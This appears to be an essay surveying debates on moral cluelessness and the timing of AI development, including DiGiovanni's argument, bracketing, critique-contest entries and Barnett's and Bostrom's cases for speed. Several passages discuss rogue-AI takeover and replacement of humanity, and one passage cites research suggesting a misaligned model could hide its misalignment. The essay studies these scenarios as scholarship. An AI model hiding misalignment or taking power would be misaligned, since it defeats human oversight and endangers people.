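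People take up safety work to prevent a catastrophe, so there is a presumption in its favour, and DiGiovanni has to point out ways it could go wrong. Frontier work has no such presumption, and his argument counts against both its supporters' and its critics' accounts of how it affects survival. His argument also makes the two kinds of work harder to separate, because one of his worries about control research is that it might speed up AI, which is a drawback only if speeding up AI is bad.

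Finding a job that was certain to do some good wouldn't necessarily help her choose, either. Suppose she got an offer worth +1 under both A and B. It would be better than the railway under both functions, so it would be robustly good. But it would be better than Speed only under B, so she would have no reason to c-prefer it to Speed.

### Would human control be better?

Many readers will reject any row in which a future run by rogue AIs is worth nearly as much as one run by kind humans. If the engineer agrees with them and values a rogue future at 0, Speed can't do any good in the example, whatever values she picks from the other ranges. Her only remaining question would be whether Speed really makes a rogue future more likely. The example therefore depends heavily on whether DiGiovanni is right to let the ranges for Rogue and Benevolent overlap.

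He wonders whether humans would think as carefully as AIs before permanently fixing their values, and whether our species is unusually stubborn about philosophy. Humans and AIs might also differ in how well they cooperate with other civilisations. If nobody from Earth settles space, aliens might settle it instead, which could be better or worse.

Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (2025), a rough research note, gives this doubt some support. Forethought thinks that if one person or a small group used AI to seize the world, the result could plausibly be worse than a takeover by the AI itself, because humans fall far short of their own moral standards and future AI systems will probably live up to those standards better than a randomly chosen human would. Someone can accept this and still think that a future in which billions of people share power would be far better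 than either kind of takeover. The note mainly weakens the argument that Speed is good because it keeps AI under human control, since she would also need to know which humans would control it.

### The record of reversals

DiGiovanni supports the empirical premise partly by pointing to how often altruists have changed their minds. If people keep discovering considerations that make seemingly good projects look bad, they probably haven't found them all. Bostrom's ladder and Yudkowsky's doubts about economic growth are examples, and DiGiovanni gives others.

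- People who warned early on that advanced AI might end humanity seemed to be doing something plainly good. They may also have created excitement that helped to launch the companies now building it, and their writing became training data in which models can read about misbehaving AI.
- Telling people that farm animals are intelligent seems likely to reduce suffering. But if people switch from clever animals to smaller ones, many more animals suffer for the same amount of meat.

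He also notices that the stakes keep growing. An altruist may start with global poverty, move on to farm animals because there are more of them, then to wild animals, then to everyone who will ever live, and finally to beings in other universes. Greaves and MacAskill suggest that a medieval altruist who cared about the distant future might have tried to spread Christianity, perhaps by force, and overlooked science altogether.

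The best challenge to this record came from Ben West in *AMA* (Tremlett and DiGiovanni, 2026), an online question session that July. He asked for a clear case in which people learned something and moved from a narrow range of estimates on one side of zero to a narrow range on the other. He guessed that most people who raised the alarm about AI had always thought it might do harm.

DiGiovanni suggested eating less beef as an example. Many people who care about animals probably thought that persuading others to do this was clearly good, until they realised that those people might eat chicken instead. He also questioned the test, arguing that someone whose estimate moves from a wide range centred above zero to a wide range centred below it was wrong to rely on her earlier verdict, even if she never felt sure of it.

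West was unconvinced, because people had known about these risks for years. He thought he had first read about the switch to smaller animals in a 2007 essay. In 2011, Bostrom named the danger of drawing attention to a hazard, and by 2015 someone was telling West that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute did more harm than good for that reason. In his view, people had misjudged these risks rather than been unaware of them. He added that effective altruists used to talk about crucial considerations a lot and now mostly refine the ones they had in 2016.

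DiGiovanni answered that many of these people were only coarsely aware. They knew that publicity might backfire, but not exactly how, so they gave the risk too little weight. That is plausible, but it lets almost any misjudged risk count as a case of unawareness, which makes the record much easier to fit to his argument. Misjudged risks are good evidence that estimates in this field should have wide margins of error. A Bayesian can widen her margins and still act on the average, so the reversals alone don't show that she should stop comparing.

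Another participant, mal_graham, thought effective altruism was too young to supply good examples and suggested gunpowder. The alchemists who discovered it were looking for eternal life and could hardly have imagined modern war. This example is much closer to pure unawareness than anything on DiGiovanni's list. But as mal_graham conceded, someone would eventually have found gunpowder anyway, so the alchemists may only have made the discovery happen sooner. West also thought such distant effects tend to be weaker than people imagine, though he agreed that a shortage of past reversals doesn't rule out future ones.

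### Do unforeseen effects cancel out?

If the engineer has no idea whether the effects she hasn't thought of favour Speed or the railway, perhaps she should expect them to cancel out and decide based on the effects she can see. MacAskill makes a similar argument about how our acts change who is born.

DiGiovanni answers with the example of a campaigner for the welfare of conscious software. The campaigner begins by assuming that the effects she hasn't thought of balance out. Then she learns that misaligned AIs could exploit public sympathy to gain power. She may suspect that she has missed more dangers like this one, or she may reason that fewer remain because she has now found one of the main ones. These two thoughts are unlikely to be exactly equal in strength, and she can't weigh them, so she can no longer assume a balance.

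Robi Rahman, commenting on the June 2026 summary, thought this helped anyone who wants to compare acts, because if a discovery reveals which way their estimates are biased, they should correct them and carry on. DiGiovanni replied that the discovery gives reasons to revise the estimates in several directions at once, which is different from giving no reason to revise them.

His example doesn't show that it was wrong to assume a balance in the first place. If a coin lands heads, one half was still the right credence before the toss. He also needs to claim that people have already made many such discoveries and know that their way of finding possibilities is biased. The engineer has heard two decades of arguments about AI, so she is more like someone who has caught several confusing glimpses of the coin.

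Robert Jones pressed this point in the question session, in comments he posted on behalf of Claude. He asked why the catch-all should differ from Joyce's urn of coins, whose possible biases balance so exactly that the right credence is one half. DiGiovanni agreed about the urn, but he thinks someone can have general reasons to doubt that a set of possibilities is balanced even if she can't name two that fail to match. She might know, for example, that she discovers possibilities in a biased way. He suggested constructing a representor by setting credences as a Bayesian would and, wherever the choice between several functions seems arbitrary, including them all.

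Jones then asked how much difference those biases could make, which seems to be the right question to ask about Speed. If the difference is limited, an act with large enough foreseeable benefits could still be better under every function. DiGiovanni has good reasons to doubt that unforeseen effects cancel exactly, but he can't measure how far they are from cancelling, and his conclusion holds only if that gap is larger than everything the engineer can foresee.

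### What the argument leaves in force

In September 2026, DiGiovanni corrected several misreadings. He claims only that the balance of impartial reasons doesn't favour one act over another, not that there are no such reasons in favour of an act. His case for cluelessness rests on positive reasons, rather than the bare possibility of unknown harm, to think that the missing considerations are weighty and point both ways. He regards the difference between everyday choices and cosmic ones as a matter of degree.

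DiGiovanni's argument applies to impartial altruism and other values concerned with very distant consequences. It doesn't affect honesty, compassion, integrity or care for the people we love, so he doesn't conclude that nothing matters. The engineer can still refuse Speed if the company would expect her to mislead the public, or accept it because she gave her word, but she can't also claim that her choice is better for the universe. DiGiovanni thinks this matters even if she ends up in the same job, because being honest about her reasons will make her more open to a better option if one appears.

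He doesn't think people must remain clueless forever. He attributes much of the problem to their lack of good enough theories of how their actions shape the far future. He guesses that they are getting slightly better at this, partly because rapid progress in AI gives them a clearer view of what will matter, and he allows that sufficiently advanced AI might overcome the problem. But by his argument, nobody can yet say whether building such AI sooner for that reason would be better.

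People who reject the argument should still work out which premise they reject, because that affects what they should work on. Some may think it is enough to act on the consequences they can assess and set aside those about which they are clueless, which philosophers call bracketing. They should probably give priority to people and animals alive now. Those who trust best guesses about the whole future should look for as many of the strange considerations as they can before deciding between Speed and Slow.

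## 2025 to August 2026: replies to the argument from unawareness

In September 2025, three months after DiGiovanni published his posts, he and three colleagues worked out how bracketing could let altruists keep choosing between acts even if his argument is right. Their paper, *Bracketing Cluelessness* (Kollin, Clifton and colleagues, 2025), formally defines bracketing.

Most of the other replies date from August 2026, when the Effective Altruism Forum held a competition for critiques of the argument. The competition received 76 essays, according to *Results* (Aldred and Tremlett 2026). The judges were DiGiovanni, Mogensen and Jesse Clifton, one of the inventors of bracketing. They awarded three prizes but withheld a prize of up to $50,000 for an outstanding solution because no essay had changed their minds significantly. Some entrants rejected one of DiGiovanni's three premises, while others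 accepted all three but denied that his conclusion follows.

### Setting aside the unclear effects

Many people feel that a donor should buy bednets even if nobody can tell how the nets will affect the world in 2300. Kollin and colleagues turn this feeling into a rule. They divide the consequences of a choice among the people it affects, and set aside the people for whom it is unclear which option is better. It is unclear if one option is better for those people under some probability functions in the donor's representor (the set of functions that represents the donor's beliefs) and the alternative is better under others.

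They illustrate the rule with Mogensen's two charities, treating all future people as a single beneficiary.

| | Child at risk of malaria | Child hoping for a wish | Future people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy bednets | 10 | 0 | −100 if resources run out, 50 if not |
| Grant a wish | 0 | 1 | −100 if resources run out, 50 if not |

If the donor grants the wish, resources have a 30 percent chance of running out, so the wish is worth 1 − 30 + 35 = 6. If she buys bednets, that chance could be anywhere from 30 to 80 percent because the population could be larger, so the nets are worth anything from −60 to 15. Neither option is better under every function. But if she sets future people aside, the nets are worth 10 and the wish is worth 1, so she should buy the nets.

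The example works as intended if the range starts at, say, 20 percent instead of 30. If the chance can't fall below 30 percent, the nets can never make future people better off, so future people's interests count clearly against the nets and she can't set them aside.

Bracketing has two forms. In the bottom-up form, the donor considers each person separately, leaves out everyone for whom the effect is unclear, and adds up the effects on the rest. In the top-down form, she looks for the largest groups of people for whom the total effect is clear, and chooses an option if the effects on all those groups favour it. Both forms favour the bednets, but they can give different answers in other cases. In another of the paper's examples, with names added here, a donor chooses between a red fund and a blue fund. Who benefits depends on the toss of a coin whose bias she knows nothing about.

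| | Ann | Bob | Carol | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red fund, heads | 1 | 10 | 0 | 11 |
| Red fund, tails | 1 | 0 | 10 | 11 |
| Blue fund, heads | 0 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Blue fund, tails | 0 | 20 | 0 | 20 |

It is unclear which fund is better for Bob, and the same is true of Carol. Bottom-up bracketing therefore excludes them both and selects the red fund because it is better for Ann, even though the blue fund does 9 units more good in total however the coin lands. Top-down bracketing selects the blue fund because the total effect on all three people is clear. Kollin and colleagues prefer the top-down form for this reason.

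An anonymous entrant, Impartial Partially, shared second prize for defending the bottom-up form. The defence starts from the idea that reasons to help come from individual people, not from totals. Ann can complain if the donor chooses the blue fund, but Bob and Carol can't complain about either fund, because nobody can say which is better for them. A donor who overrides Ann's complaint therefore does so for the sake of a total, not for anyone in particular.

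Mogensen wasn't entirely convinced. In comments that Aldred and Tremlett published, he suggests calling whoever would get the 20 units "Twiggy". The red fund is certain to be worse for Twiggy, so Twiggy does have a complaint. The number of complaints seems to depend on how we pick people out, which adds another source of uncertainty. The essay made DiGiovanni more favourable to the bottom-up form, though he thinks moments in people's lives may matter more fundamentally than whole people.

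### Bracketing a speed-up

Suppose the engineer would make a new drug available sooner by taking Speed instead of Neutral. The patients would gain 8 units in total, and people who lose their jobs to AI sooner would lose 5. Everyone else, including everyone not yet born, might gain or lose up to 4. The figures are invented, and each group counts as one beneficiary.

| Group | Effect of Speed |
|---|---|
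| Patients and people who lose their jobs | +3 |
| Patients and everyone else | +4 to +12 |
| People who lose their jobs and everyone else | −9 to −1 |
| All three | −1 to +7 |

Under bottom-up bracketing, she leaves out "everyone else" and chooses Speed, because 8 − 5 is positive. Top-down bracketing does not determine a choice, because the effect on all three groups together is unclear, and Speed is better for two of the three pairs of groups and worse for the third.

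Now suppose that everyone else might gain or lose up to 1,000 units. The net effect on any group that includes them is then unclear, so only the patients and the people who lose their jobs count, and both forms of bracketing favour Speed. There was no verdict before, and there is a clear one now because she knows less about how her work affects the rest of humanity. A defender could say that bracketing should work this way, since unclear effects are no reason to ignore clear ones. This defence is easier to accept when the unclear effects are distant changes in population than when they include whether everyone survives.

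Setting aside the distant future doesn't remove the risk from AI either. One commenter on the theory objected that people who worry about AI expect it might soon kill the very people who receive bednets. A patient with weeks to live would still clearly gain from an earlier drug, but for a healthy 20-year-old the benefit of better medicine might not be worth a higher risk of catastrophe. (Matthew Barnett relied on near-term effects when he argued for speed in early 2026.)

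The verdict also depends on how she divides up the consequences. Her choice of job affects who is born. Anyone who will exist only if she makes a particular choice, and whose life will be miserable, has a clear complaint against that choice, whether it is taking Speed or staying at the railway. She can't leave these people out, and she can't weigh their complaints against each other. *Impartial Partially* accepts that people like this may bring cluelessness back, depending on how many there are.

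Kollin and colleagues suggest dividing the world into regions of space and time instead. For example, it is unclear which job would make life better in Lisbon in 2200, so that region is left out of the comparison, whoever lives there. Bracketing then gives much more guidance, but it is hard to see why regions should matter morally when only the people in them can gain or lose.

Both forms can also rank options in a circle, because each comparison may set aside different people. To avoid money pumps, Kollin and colleagues first discard any plan that includes a step worse under every function than some other workable plan, and use bracketing only to choose among the rest. They suspect this version goes wrong when a person could gather information that would change whom she should set aside. This is a serious problem for the engineer, because one of her reasons for taking Speed is to learn how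 frontier models fail.

### Acting on a best guess

Chappell (2026), in *Why I favor fallibilism over cluelessness*, points out that a question can be very hard without being unanswerable. He is often deeply unsure which of two acts would be better, but he takes cluelessness to be the much stronger claim that nobody could reach a reasonable view however carefully they investigated. He thinks we can reasonably expect a nuclear war to be bad for the world. He is more confident of conclusions like this than that DiGiovanni's premises are all true, so he rejects the argument. He also thinks a particular credence can be the right one even if nobody can describe a procedure for finding it.

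Chappell also proposes assuming by default that acts that look good in the short run are more likely than not to be good in the long run. This slightly favours Speed, because people find new models useful straight away, while the harm from lost preparation appears only later. But he allows for many exceptions, and critics of fast AI development think it is one of them.

Jim Buhler, another entrant, replied by imagining an "Anti-Richard" who is as thoughtful as Richard Yetter Chappell but whose best guess is that nuclear war would be good for the world. Anti-Richard reasons that survivors might build a more careful civilisation, or that aliens with better values might settle space in our place. Buhler asked why anyone should trust one man's judgment over the other's. He argued that we can trust our belief that jumping off a cliff is deadly because people who believed otherwise died, but that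 nothing similar has eliminated false beliefs about the next billion years. Chappell answered that one can challenge any belief this way, even the belief that the future will resemble the past, and that people ultimately have to examine the claims and decide which are more credible.

The engineer can find well-informed people who disagree with her about faster AI, which is much more disputed than nuclear war. So Chappell could be right about nuclear war even if the engineer has no reliable answer about Speed. On his view, she should keep investigating and then act on whatever seems most credible to her.

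Michael Dickens, whose essay made the judges' shortlist, argues that unawareness is a problem for every decision. He says that even in DiGiovanni's sandwich example, nobody can measure the possibilities they are unaware of. He places forecasts on a scale from dice to the far future, with politics in between, and sees no reason to declare everything beyond a certain point unpredictable.

Dickens and DiGiovanni also disagree about an example that bears on Slow. Suppose someone has no idea whether a pause in AI development would make extinction less likely, and she sees the number of signatures on an open letter calling for a pause rise from nearly 34,000 to 40,000. DiGiovanni thinks she should still have no idea. Dickens would count the extra signatures as evidence for a pause if they came faster than he expected, though a little more thought might change his mind by more than the signatures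 did. If her credence that a pause helps was exactly 50 percent, even weak evidence should lead her to favour one. But if her credence spanned 30 to 70 percent, the signatures might move it to 31 to 71 percent, and she would be no closer to a decision.

West (2026), in *Unawareness as a computational constraint*, tries to measure how likely more thought is to reverse a decision. He treats much of our unawareness as unfinished thinking. In the beef example, campaigners already had the relevant facts but hadn't put them together. Let v be someone's current estimate of how much better one act is than another, and s the typical amount by which she expects further thought to change it. If she can't predict the direction of the change, then

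chance of a reversal ≤ 1 / (1 + (v/s)²)

If v is three times s, the chance is at most 10 percent, and she can stop thinking and act. West expects people to reach that point fairly quickly because they tend to think of the most important considerations first. The chess program Stockfish does something similar, searching for longer when its preferred move keeps changing. One commenter objected that chess engines can draw on huge numbers of similar games, but that nobody has comparable experience of shaping the far future.

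Averaging functions A and B equally gives Speed a value of −1. If the engineer expects further thought to move this figure by about 5 units, the formula shows only that the chance of a reversal is at most 96 percent, which hardly helps her. West accepts that this limit may not be low, and that a stable estimate can still be wrong because the evidence behind it is poor.

### Learning by acting

*The Learning Trap* (2026) uses simulations to compare ways of acting under cluelessness. Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 wrote the essay and the code, and the software engineer who submitted them reproduced the results. In the first simulation, an agent makes 500 choices in a row, each between ten projects, about half of which do harm, and a safe option worth zero. After trying a project, the agent sees a noisy measure of the result. The totals below are averages over 300 runs.

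| Agent | How it chooses | Average total |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian | Starts with one probability function and updates it | about 661 |
| Free-picker | Has a wide representor and picks at random from the options that maximality permits | about 670 |
| Defaulter | Has the same representor but tries a project only if it beats the safe option under every function | 0 |
| Random | Picks projects at random and ignores the results | close to 0 |

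The defaulter never tried a project in any of the 300 runs. Because it never acted, it got no results to narrow its estimates, which stayed too wide to justify acting. The free-picker began with eleven permitted options, had fewer than two on average by step 100, and ended with one. It did as well as the Bayesian, and which of the two came out ahead varied with the random numbers.

In the second simulation, an agent chooses once between two acts and never learns what happened. Over 200,000 trials, acting on a best guess gained 0.001 on average, which was no better than tossing a coin. The essay concedes that DiGiovanni is right about such cases.

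In the third model, an agent can stay in a familiar field worth 1 unit per step or explore an unfamiliar one. The new field yields 2 units per step if it is favourable, but if it is harmful, the agent loses 50 units once and goes back. Over T steps, compared with staying, the explorer gains T units if the field is favourable and loses 51 if it is harmful (the 50 units plus one missed step), so exploring is worthwhile if the chance of a favourable field is above 51/(T + 51). This threshold is 84 percent for 10 steps, 34 percent for 100 and 9 percent for 500. Someone whose representor includes chances from 15 to 90 percent should therefore explore if she has 500 steps, because every function in it favours exploring. With only 250 steps, the threshold is 17 percent, which falls within her range, so the choice is unclear.

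DiGiovanni replied that he had never recommended inaction as a default. He also thought that finding some new considerations is much easier than finding all the ones that could reverse a decision, and that nobody knows how many steps we have.

The explorer in the model always survives the first visit. If a harmful field ended everything, the explorer could lose T as well as gain it, and the threshold would be 50 percent however long the horizon. The engineer can try the frontier lab for a year and resign, but if her work contributes to an existential catastrophe, humanity can't go back. She would also get feedback on whether her training methods worked, not on the long-run future.

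### Drawing lots between the jobs

Elliott Thornley won first prize with an essay that tries to find justified preferences even if DiGiovanni's premises are true. In his main example, you can save 100 lives if a certain claim is true, save 100 lives if it is false, or save one life for certain. You know so little about the claim that your representor contains probabilities from below 1 percent to above 99 percent. Neither gamble is better than saving one life for certain under every probability function in it. But if you toss a fair coin to choose between the gambles, you can expect to save 50 lives under every function, so you should prefer the coin toss to saving one life for certain.

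The engineer can do the same with a weighted lottery that gives Speed a probability of 0.44 and Slow a probability of 0.56.

| | Function A | Function B |
|---|---|---|
| Lottery | 0.44 × 4 − 0.56 × 3 = +0.08 | 0.56 × 5 − 0.44 × 6 = +0.16 |
| Neutral | 0 | 0 |

The lottery is better than the railway under both functions, so she has a justified preference after all. But this holds only if the probability of Speed is between about 43 and 45 percent. With a fair coin, she would expect +0.5 under A and −0.5 under B. If the pause campaign were worth +4 under B instead of +5, no lottery would beat the railway under both functions. Her preference therefore depends on exact figures that she can't have on DiGiovanni's view.

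Thornley uses lotteries to rule options out, and doesn't recommend that people actually draw lots. If an option isn't best under any function, then under standard assumptions some lottery beats it, and he thinks choosing that option is wrong even if nobody can work out which lottery does. Like E-admissibility, his rule permits Speed and Slow and excludes the railway. To find a permissible option, people can start with the probabilities they would give if they had to name a number.

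He also suggests comparing an option with its close neighbours. A $5 gift to the Make-A-Wish Foundation is unlikely to be better for the world than both a $4.99 gift and a $5.01 gift, so he rules it out. One commenter pointed out that the donor might judge all three gifts equally good, in which case nothing shows that the $5 gift is worse than any other option.

In comments that Aldred and Tremlett published, Clifton called it "a really neat argument", but it didn't change his mind about cluelessness, because an option can be the best under one function and terrible under another. His example was continuing to work for "a relatively responsible AI lab", which might be best under one function, while another implies that the employee should leave and campaign for a pause. Speed is also such an option, worth +4 under A and −6 under B. Clifton doesn't want such weak support to override other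 plausible moral views, so he might still let her stay if ordinary morality clearly favoured the railway.

He also finds it odd to require the engineer to prefer the lottery, since she would know beforehand that, whichever job she drew, she would no longer prefer it to the railway.

### Verdicts in degrees

Magnus Vinding, who shared second prize, thinks the trouble arises because maximality lets a single function stop us from calling an act better. In *Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification* (2026), he imagines a group of beings who face lifelong torture. An act might prevent all of it, but at worst would add a nanosecond of torture. Maximality permits doing nothing, because the act isn't better under every function. Vinding thinks we should still be able to say that the act is better to a high degree.

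One of his formulas compares two options by their ranges of expected values. It divides the difference between the ranges' midpoints by the sum of their half-widths. If one option has the higher expected value under every function, it is better to degree 1 and the formula isn't needed.

| | Range | Midpoint | Half-width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | −6 to +4 | −1 | 5 |
| Neutral | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Slow | −3 to +5 | +1 | 4 |

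Compared with Neutral, Speed scores −1/5 (−0.2) and Slow scores 1/4 (+0.25). Slow is better than Speed to degree 2/9, or about 0.22, so the engineer should lean slightly towards the pause campaign. Vinding wants people to commit in proportion to these degrees, so the engineer might take the job but keep looking for reasons to change her mind.

The midpoint depends only on the two ends of a range, so an outlier can have a large effect here too. Suppose the engineer adds a third function to her representor, under which Speed is worth +20. Speed's range becomes −6 to +20, with a midpoint of 7 and a half-width of 13, and its score against Neutral rises from −0.2 to +0.54. Adding this one function reverses the verdict, so it has at least as much influence as Vinding objected to under maximality. He offers the formula only as a simple illustration and thinks better ones may exist.

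Clifton objected that adding the same background effects to both options can also flip the verdict. Vinding worked through a case with four functions, in which the background adds −1, −1, +1 and +1.

| | Expected value under the four functions | Range | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option X | 1, −1, −1, −1 | −1 to 1 | 0 |
| Option Y | 0, 0, 0, −2 | −2 to 0 | −1 |
| X with background | 0, −2, 0, 0 | −2 to 0 | −1 |
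| Y with background | −1, −1, 1, −1 | −1 to 1 | 0 |

X is ahead of Y at first and behind it afterwards, although the difference between them under each function hasn't changed. Vinding replied that this reversal may be reasonable if we are comparing our expectations about total outcomes, and that it happens only where maximality gives no ranking. But the engineer's choice between Speed and Slow could then depend on facts about the future that neither job affects.

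Mogensen wonders how a degree could answer the question of whether one option is at least as good as another, which seems to call for a yes or a no. DiGiovanni mainly worries that the ends of the ranges are too vague. When he considers everything an act might lead to, he sees no reason to put the upper end further from zero than the lower end, and without one the midpoint is useless. Vinding thinks there is still enough evidence to tell some strategies apart.

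He would put effort into research that improves our estimates, and into building up money and capable people for later use, because these should be useful whichever considerations turn up next. DiGiovanni replied that the side effects of such work are just as hard to assess. The engineer's case supports DiGiovanni, since frontier labs are a good place to earn money and acquire skills, but by working at one she would also speed up the arrival of more capable AI.

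### Where cluelessness begins

Even DiGiovanni doesn't think people would be clueless in every imaginable situation. In Buhler's short story *The Train to Arbitraryland* (2026), which was on the judges' shortlist, each stop on a train's route is a choice a little less clear than the last. The passengers should get off before the train reaches a country where people's preferences about the good of the world are no better justified than the opposite preferences.

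One reply considers a series of choices, starting with whether to press a button that is certain to end humanity. The second is whether to stop a superintelligence that is trying to kill everyone. If no one stopped it, it might fail and leave survivors who were more careful afterwards, but this is too unlikely to matter much. In later cases the attackers are less capable, so humanity is more likely to survive and learn from the attack. The first realistic case is whether to try to persuade the US government to take the risk of nuclear extinction more seriously. One person who considers the series always stops being able to judge which option is better well before this case, though she can't say exactly where.

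Buhler wants defenders of the argument to explain why no real choices fall on the clear side of the border. He doesn't claim to have found one himself. A commenter suspected that the early stops are clear only because the story specifies the long-run consequences in advance. Buhler replied that nobody knows for certain whether the superintelligence would succeed, yet stopping it still seems right.

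The engineer could arrange work on AI along a similar line. It might start with releasing a system that its makers expect to kill everyone, continue with helping a reckless company overtake a careful one, and end with a routine job at the careful company. She could confidently refuse the first and still not know where on the line her preferences stop being justified, or whether Speed lies beyond that point.

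## Early 2026: the case for speed from benefits to people now alive

The engineer can't tell whether Speed would make the distant future better or worse. Barnett (2026), in *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, published that January, thinks nobody can, so people should judge faster AI by what it does for the billions now alive. (A longtermist gives great weight to how present choices affect the far future.) His argument runs roughly as follows.

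1. Nobody can predict what a policy will do over billions of years. Experts on housing have plenty of data and still disagree about the next twenty or thirty.
2. We should therefore decide about AI as we decide about housing, surgery or war, by the consequences we can foresee. Hardly anyone would support a ruinous war because someone had calculated that it would pay off over the next billion years.
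3. Longtermists treat extinction as an exception because it would cancel a vast future, as Bostrom argued in "Astronomical Waste". This makes sense for an asteroid, which might leave nobody to settle space. But AI systems that destroyed humanity would still exist, and could build a civilisation of their own. Barnett calls this a "catastrophe of replacement".
4. The loss would then be the deaths of about eight billion people. That would be terrible, but we can weigh it against the lives AI might save.
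5. An AI capable enough to kill everyone would also be capable enough to transform medicine, so delay costs lives.
6. Extinction from AI is very unlikely, and delay would hardly make it less likely. Aeroplanes, lifts and anaesthesia became safe because people used them widely and fixed what went wrong.

Barnett has a professional stake in speed. In *Mechanize, Inc* (2025), Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil announced a start-up that builds simulated workplaces for training AI agents, and said they wanted to automate the whole economy as soon as possible. In August 2026 Google proposed to pay $1.5 billion for the start-up's technology and talent, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google targets AI startup Mechanize's technology and talent in proposed $1.5B deal* (2026). Barnett's stake is a reason to check his estimates carefully, but it doesn't affect whether his conclusion follows from them.

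### The cost of a year's delay

Barnett would accept a year's delay if it lowered the probability of human extinction by ten percentage points. He would reject a decade's delay that lowered it by one point, because he thinks nearly a billion people whom AI could have saved would die during that decade.

The first trade lowers extinction risk by ten percentage points per year of delay and the second by a tenth of a point. The break-even rate lies between them. About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year. With eight billion people alive, one percentage point of extinction risk amounts to 80 million expected deaths. If AI would prevent every ordinary death, a year's delay therefore breaks even when it lowers the risk by about 0.8 points. Using Barnett's figure of nearly a billion deaths in a decade, the break-even reduction would be a little above one point.

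The same calculation can be applied to one person's work. On the crude estimate that an extra researcher brings a year's progress forward by an hour and a half, an engineer's year at Speed would save about 10,600 lives. The engineer would cancel this benefit by raising extinction risk by about one in 750,000. An increase of one in six trillion was enough to cancel the benefit when the benefit was earlier settlement of space and the loss was humanity's entire future.

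Charlie Guthmann, commenting on Barnett's post, doubted that AI would save so many people so quickly. The GLP-1 drugs now used for weight loss were in development for half a century, and he thought approval would take at least seven years even if AI could invent a drug instantly. Many people also smoke or drink too much although they know the danger. Even with slow approvals, a year's delay to AI would mean another year's worth of patients die, because the cures would come in, say, 2041 instead of 2040. But the delay would cause fewer deaths if AI couldn't prevent them all. If it could prevent only half, the break-even figure would fall to about 0.4 points.

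Another commenter, Guy Raveh, suggested speeding up biological tools such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, while slowing down large language models. Barnett replied that better medical research alone achieves little. More money for it in 1925 would not have put MRI machines in hospitals, because the machines needed other industries, such as large plants for liquefying helium. He expects general-purpose agents to do far more for health than AlphaFold, and thinks they are dangerous for the same reason they are useful. He may be right that no one can completely separate the usefulness from the danger, but every life a narrow tool saves still reduces the harm of waiting for general-purpose agents.

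Barnett favors speed mainly because of his last step, the claim that delay hardly reduces the risk. The history he cites supports using a technology widely, which isn't the same as developing it faster. The commenter titotal pointed out that people find it harder to adapt when change is very quick. Engineers could also learn from plane crashes because each crash left most people unharmed.

Barnett adds that current models behave well in the vast majority of conversations, and he sees no evidence that they are only pretending. But in *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström points to research, some of it by Anthropic, suggesting that models are beginning to understand their own situation, which could lead a misaligned system to hide its misalignment.

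### Does an unpredictable future drop out?

If everyone dies in 2030, there will be no humans in the year 3000, and we can know this while knowing nearly nothing else about that year. Guthmann imagines going back five million years and trying to guess how the arrival of humans would affect chimpanzees. He couldn't have predicted much in detail, but he might have guessed that humans would dominate and that there would be fewer chimpanzees. Barnett most needs the comparison with housing policy to hold for extinction, but it is weakest there because extinction is one of the few events with an obvious effect on the distant future.

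Barnett's argument is stronger for other long-run effects. But being unable to assess an effect doesn't by itself make it irrelevant. Greaves showed that unforeseeable effects cancel out when the possibilities on each side match, and the effects of losing preparation time don't match. Barnett needs a rule such as bracketing to set them aside anyway, and bracketing has its own difficulties about how to divide up the consequences. He offers only the observation that most people already decide this way. Guthmann wasn't impressed, since the same reasoning would also rule out much of what effective altruists do.

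The benefits may be hard to foresee too. Vasco Grilo, who broadly agreed with Barnett, suggested that how far ahead people can predict depends on how much the world changes, not on how many years pass. If the economy grew ten times as fast, he would expect forecasts that now reach a few decades ahead to reach only a few years. The cures Barnett hopes for would arrive during such a period of rapid change. Guthmann mainly objected that Barnett claims ignorance about the harms while treating the benefits as guaranteed.

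### Replacement by AI

Barnett's third step seems to require that a civilisation of AIs would be worth about as much as a human one. David Denkenberger objected that the two values would have to match to within far less than one part in a billion. Barnett puts the number of future lives at stake in Bostrom's argument at more than 10²³. If an AI civilisation were worth just a billionth less, the difference would equal 10¹⁴ lives, thousands of times the present population.

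Barnett answered that Denkenberger was comparing a universe run by humans forever with one run by AIs forever. Barnett thinks humans will probably lose control eventually, so preventing a takeover now would only extend human control for a while, and even thousands of years are brief on an astronomical scale. Denkenberger also expects humans to lose control, but he isn't certain. If there is a one-in-a-billion chance that preventing a takeover would keep humans in control permanently, and this would make the future 1 percent better, the expected gain is 10²³ × 10⁻⁹ × 0.01 = 10¹² lives, more than a hundred times the number of people now alive.

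To avoid this result, Barnett has to say that the chance of lasting human control is even smaller, or that nobody knows whether humans or AIs would make better use of the universe. The first claim is a confident forecast about the very long run, which he says nobody can make. The second is consistent with his scepticism, and DiGiovanni and Forethought have given some reasons for it. But if we don't know which future would be better, we can't say replacement would be only a local disaster. It might be an astronomical loss or gain, so Barnett again needs a reason to ignore both possibilities.

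Other commenters questioned whether AIs would be real successors to humanity. Toby Tremlett pointed out that someone might use AI to make a biological weapon before AI systems could look after themselves. If it killed everyone, the power stations would fail and the AIs would stop as well. Dylan Richardson thought AI minds might be much stranger than ours, perhaps with experiences that begin and end with each task, or with no experiences at all. In the post, Barnett responds that people who fear a future without consciousness, which Bostrom once described as "a Disneyland without children", assume without justification that only biological matter can produce minds of moral value. Even if he is right that computers could be conscious, the AIs that replaced us might not be, or might not enjoy their experiences.

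### Bostrom's surgery

A month later, Bostrom (2026) did a similar calculation in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. Barnett focuses on people now alive because he thinks effects on everyone else are too hard to predict, whereas Bostrom does so by assumption, to find out what follows from a person-affecting view. Bostrom leaves the impersonal view, which also counts everyone who might ever live, for future work. He also sets aside what he calls arcane considerations, such as aliens, conscious software and the possibility that we live in a simulation, though he thinks they matter.

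Some critics compare building superintelligence to Russian roulette. Bostrom thinks it is more like risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient, since everyone now alive will die within a few decades without much better medicine. He begins with a choice between launching superintelligence today and never launching it. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left. With it, he supposes, medicine could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old in a rich country, who has about a 0.07 percent chance of dying in a given year. At that rate people would live for another 1,400 years on average. If x is the probability that the launch kills everyone, it raises life expectancy when

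(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

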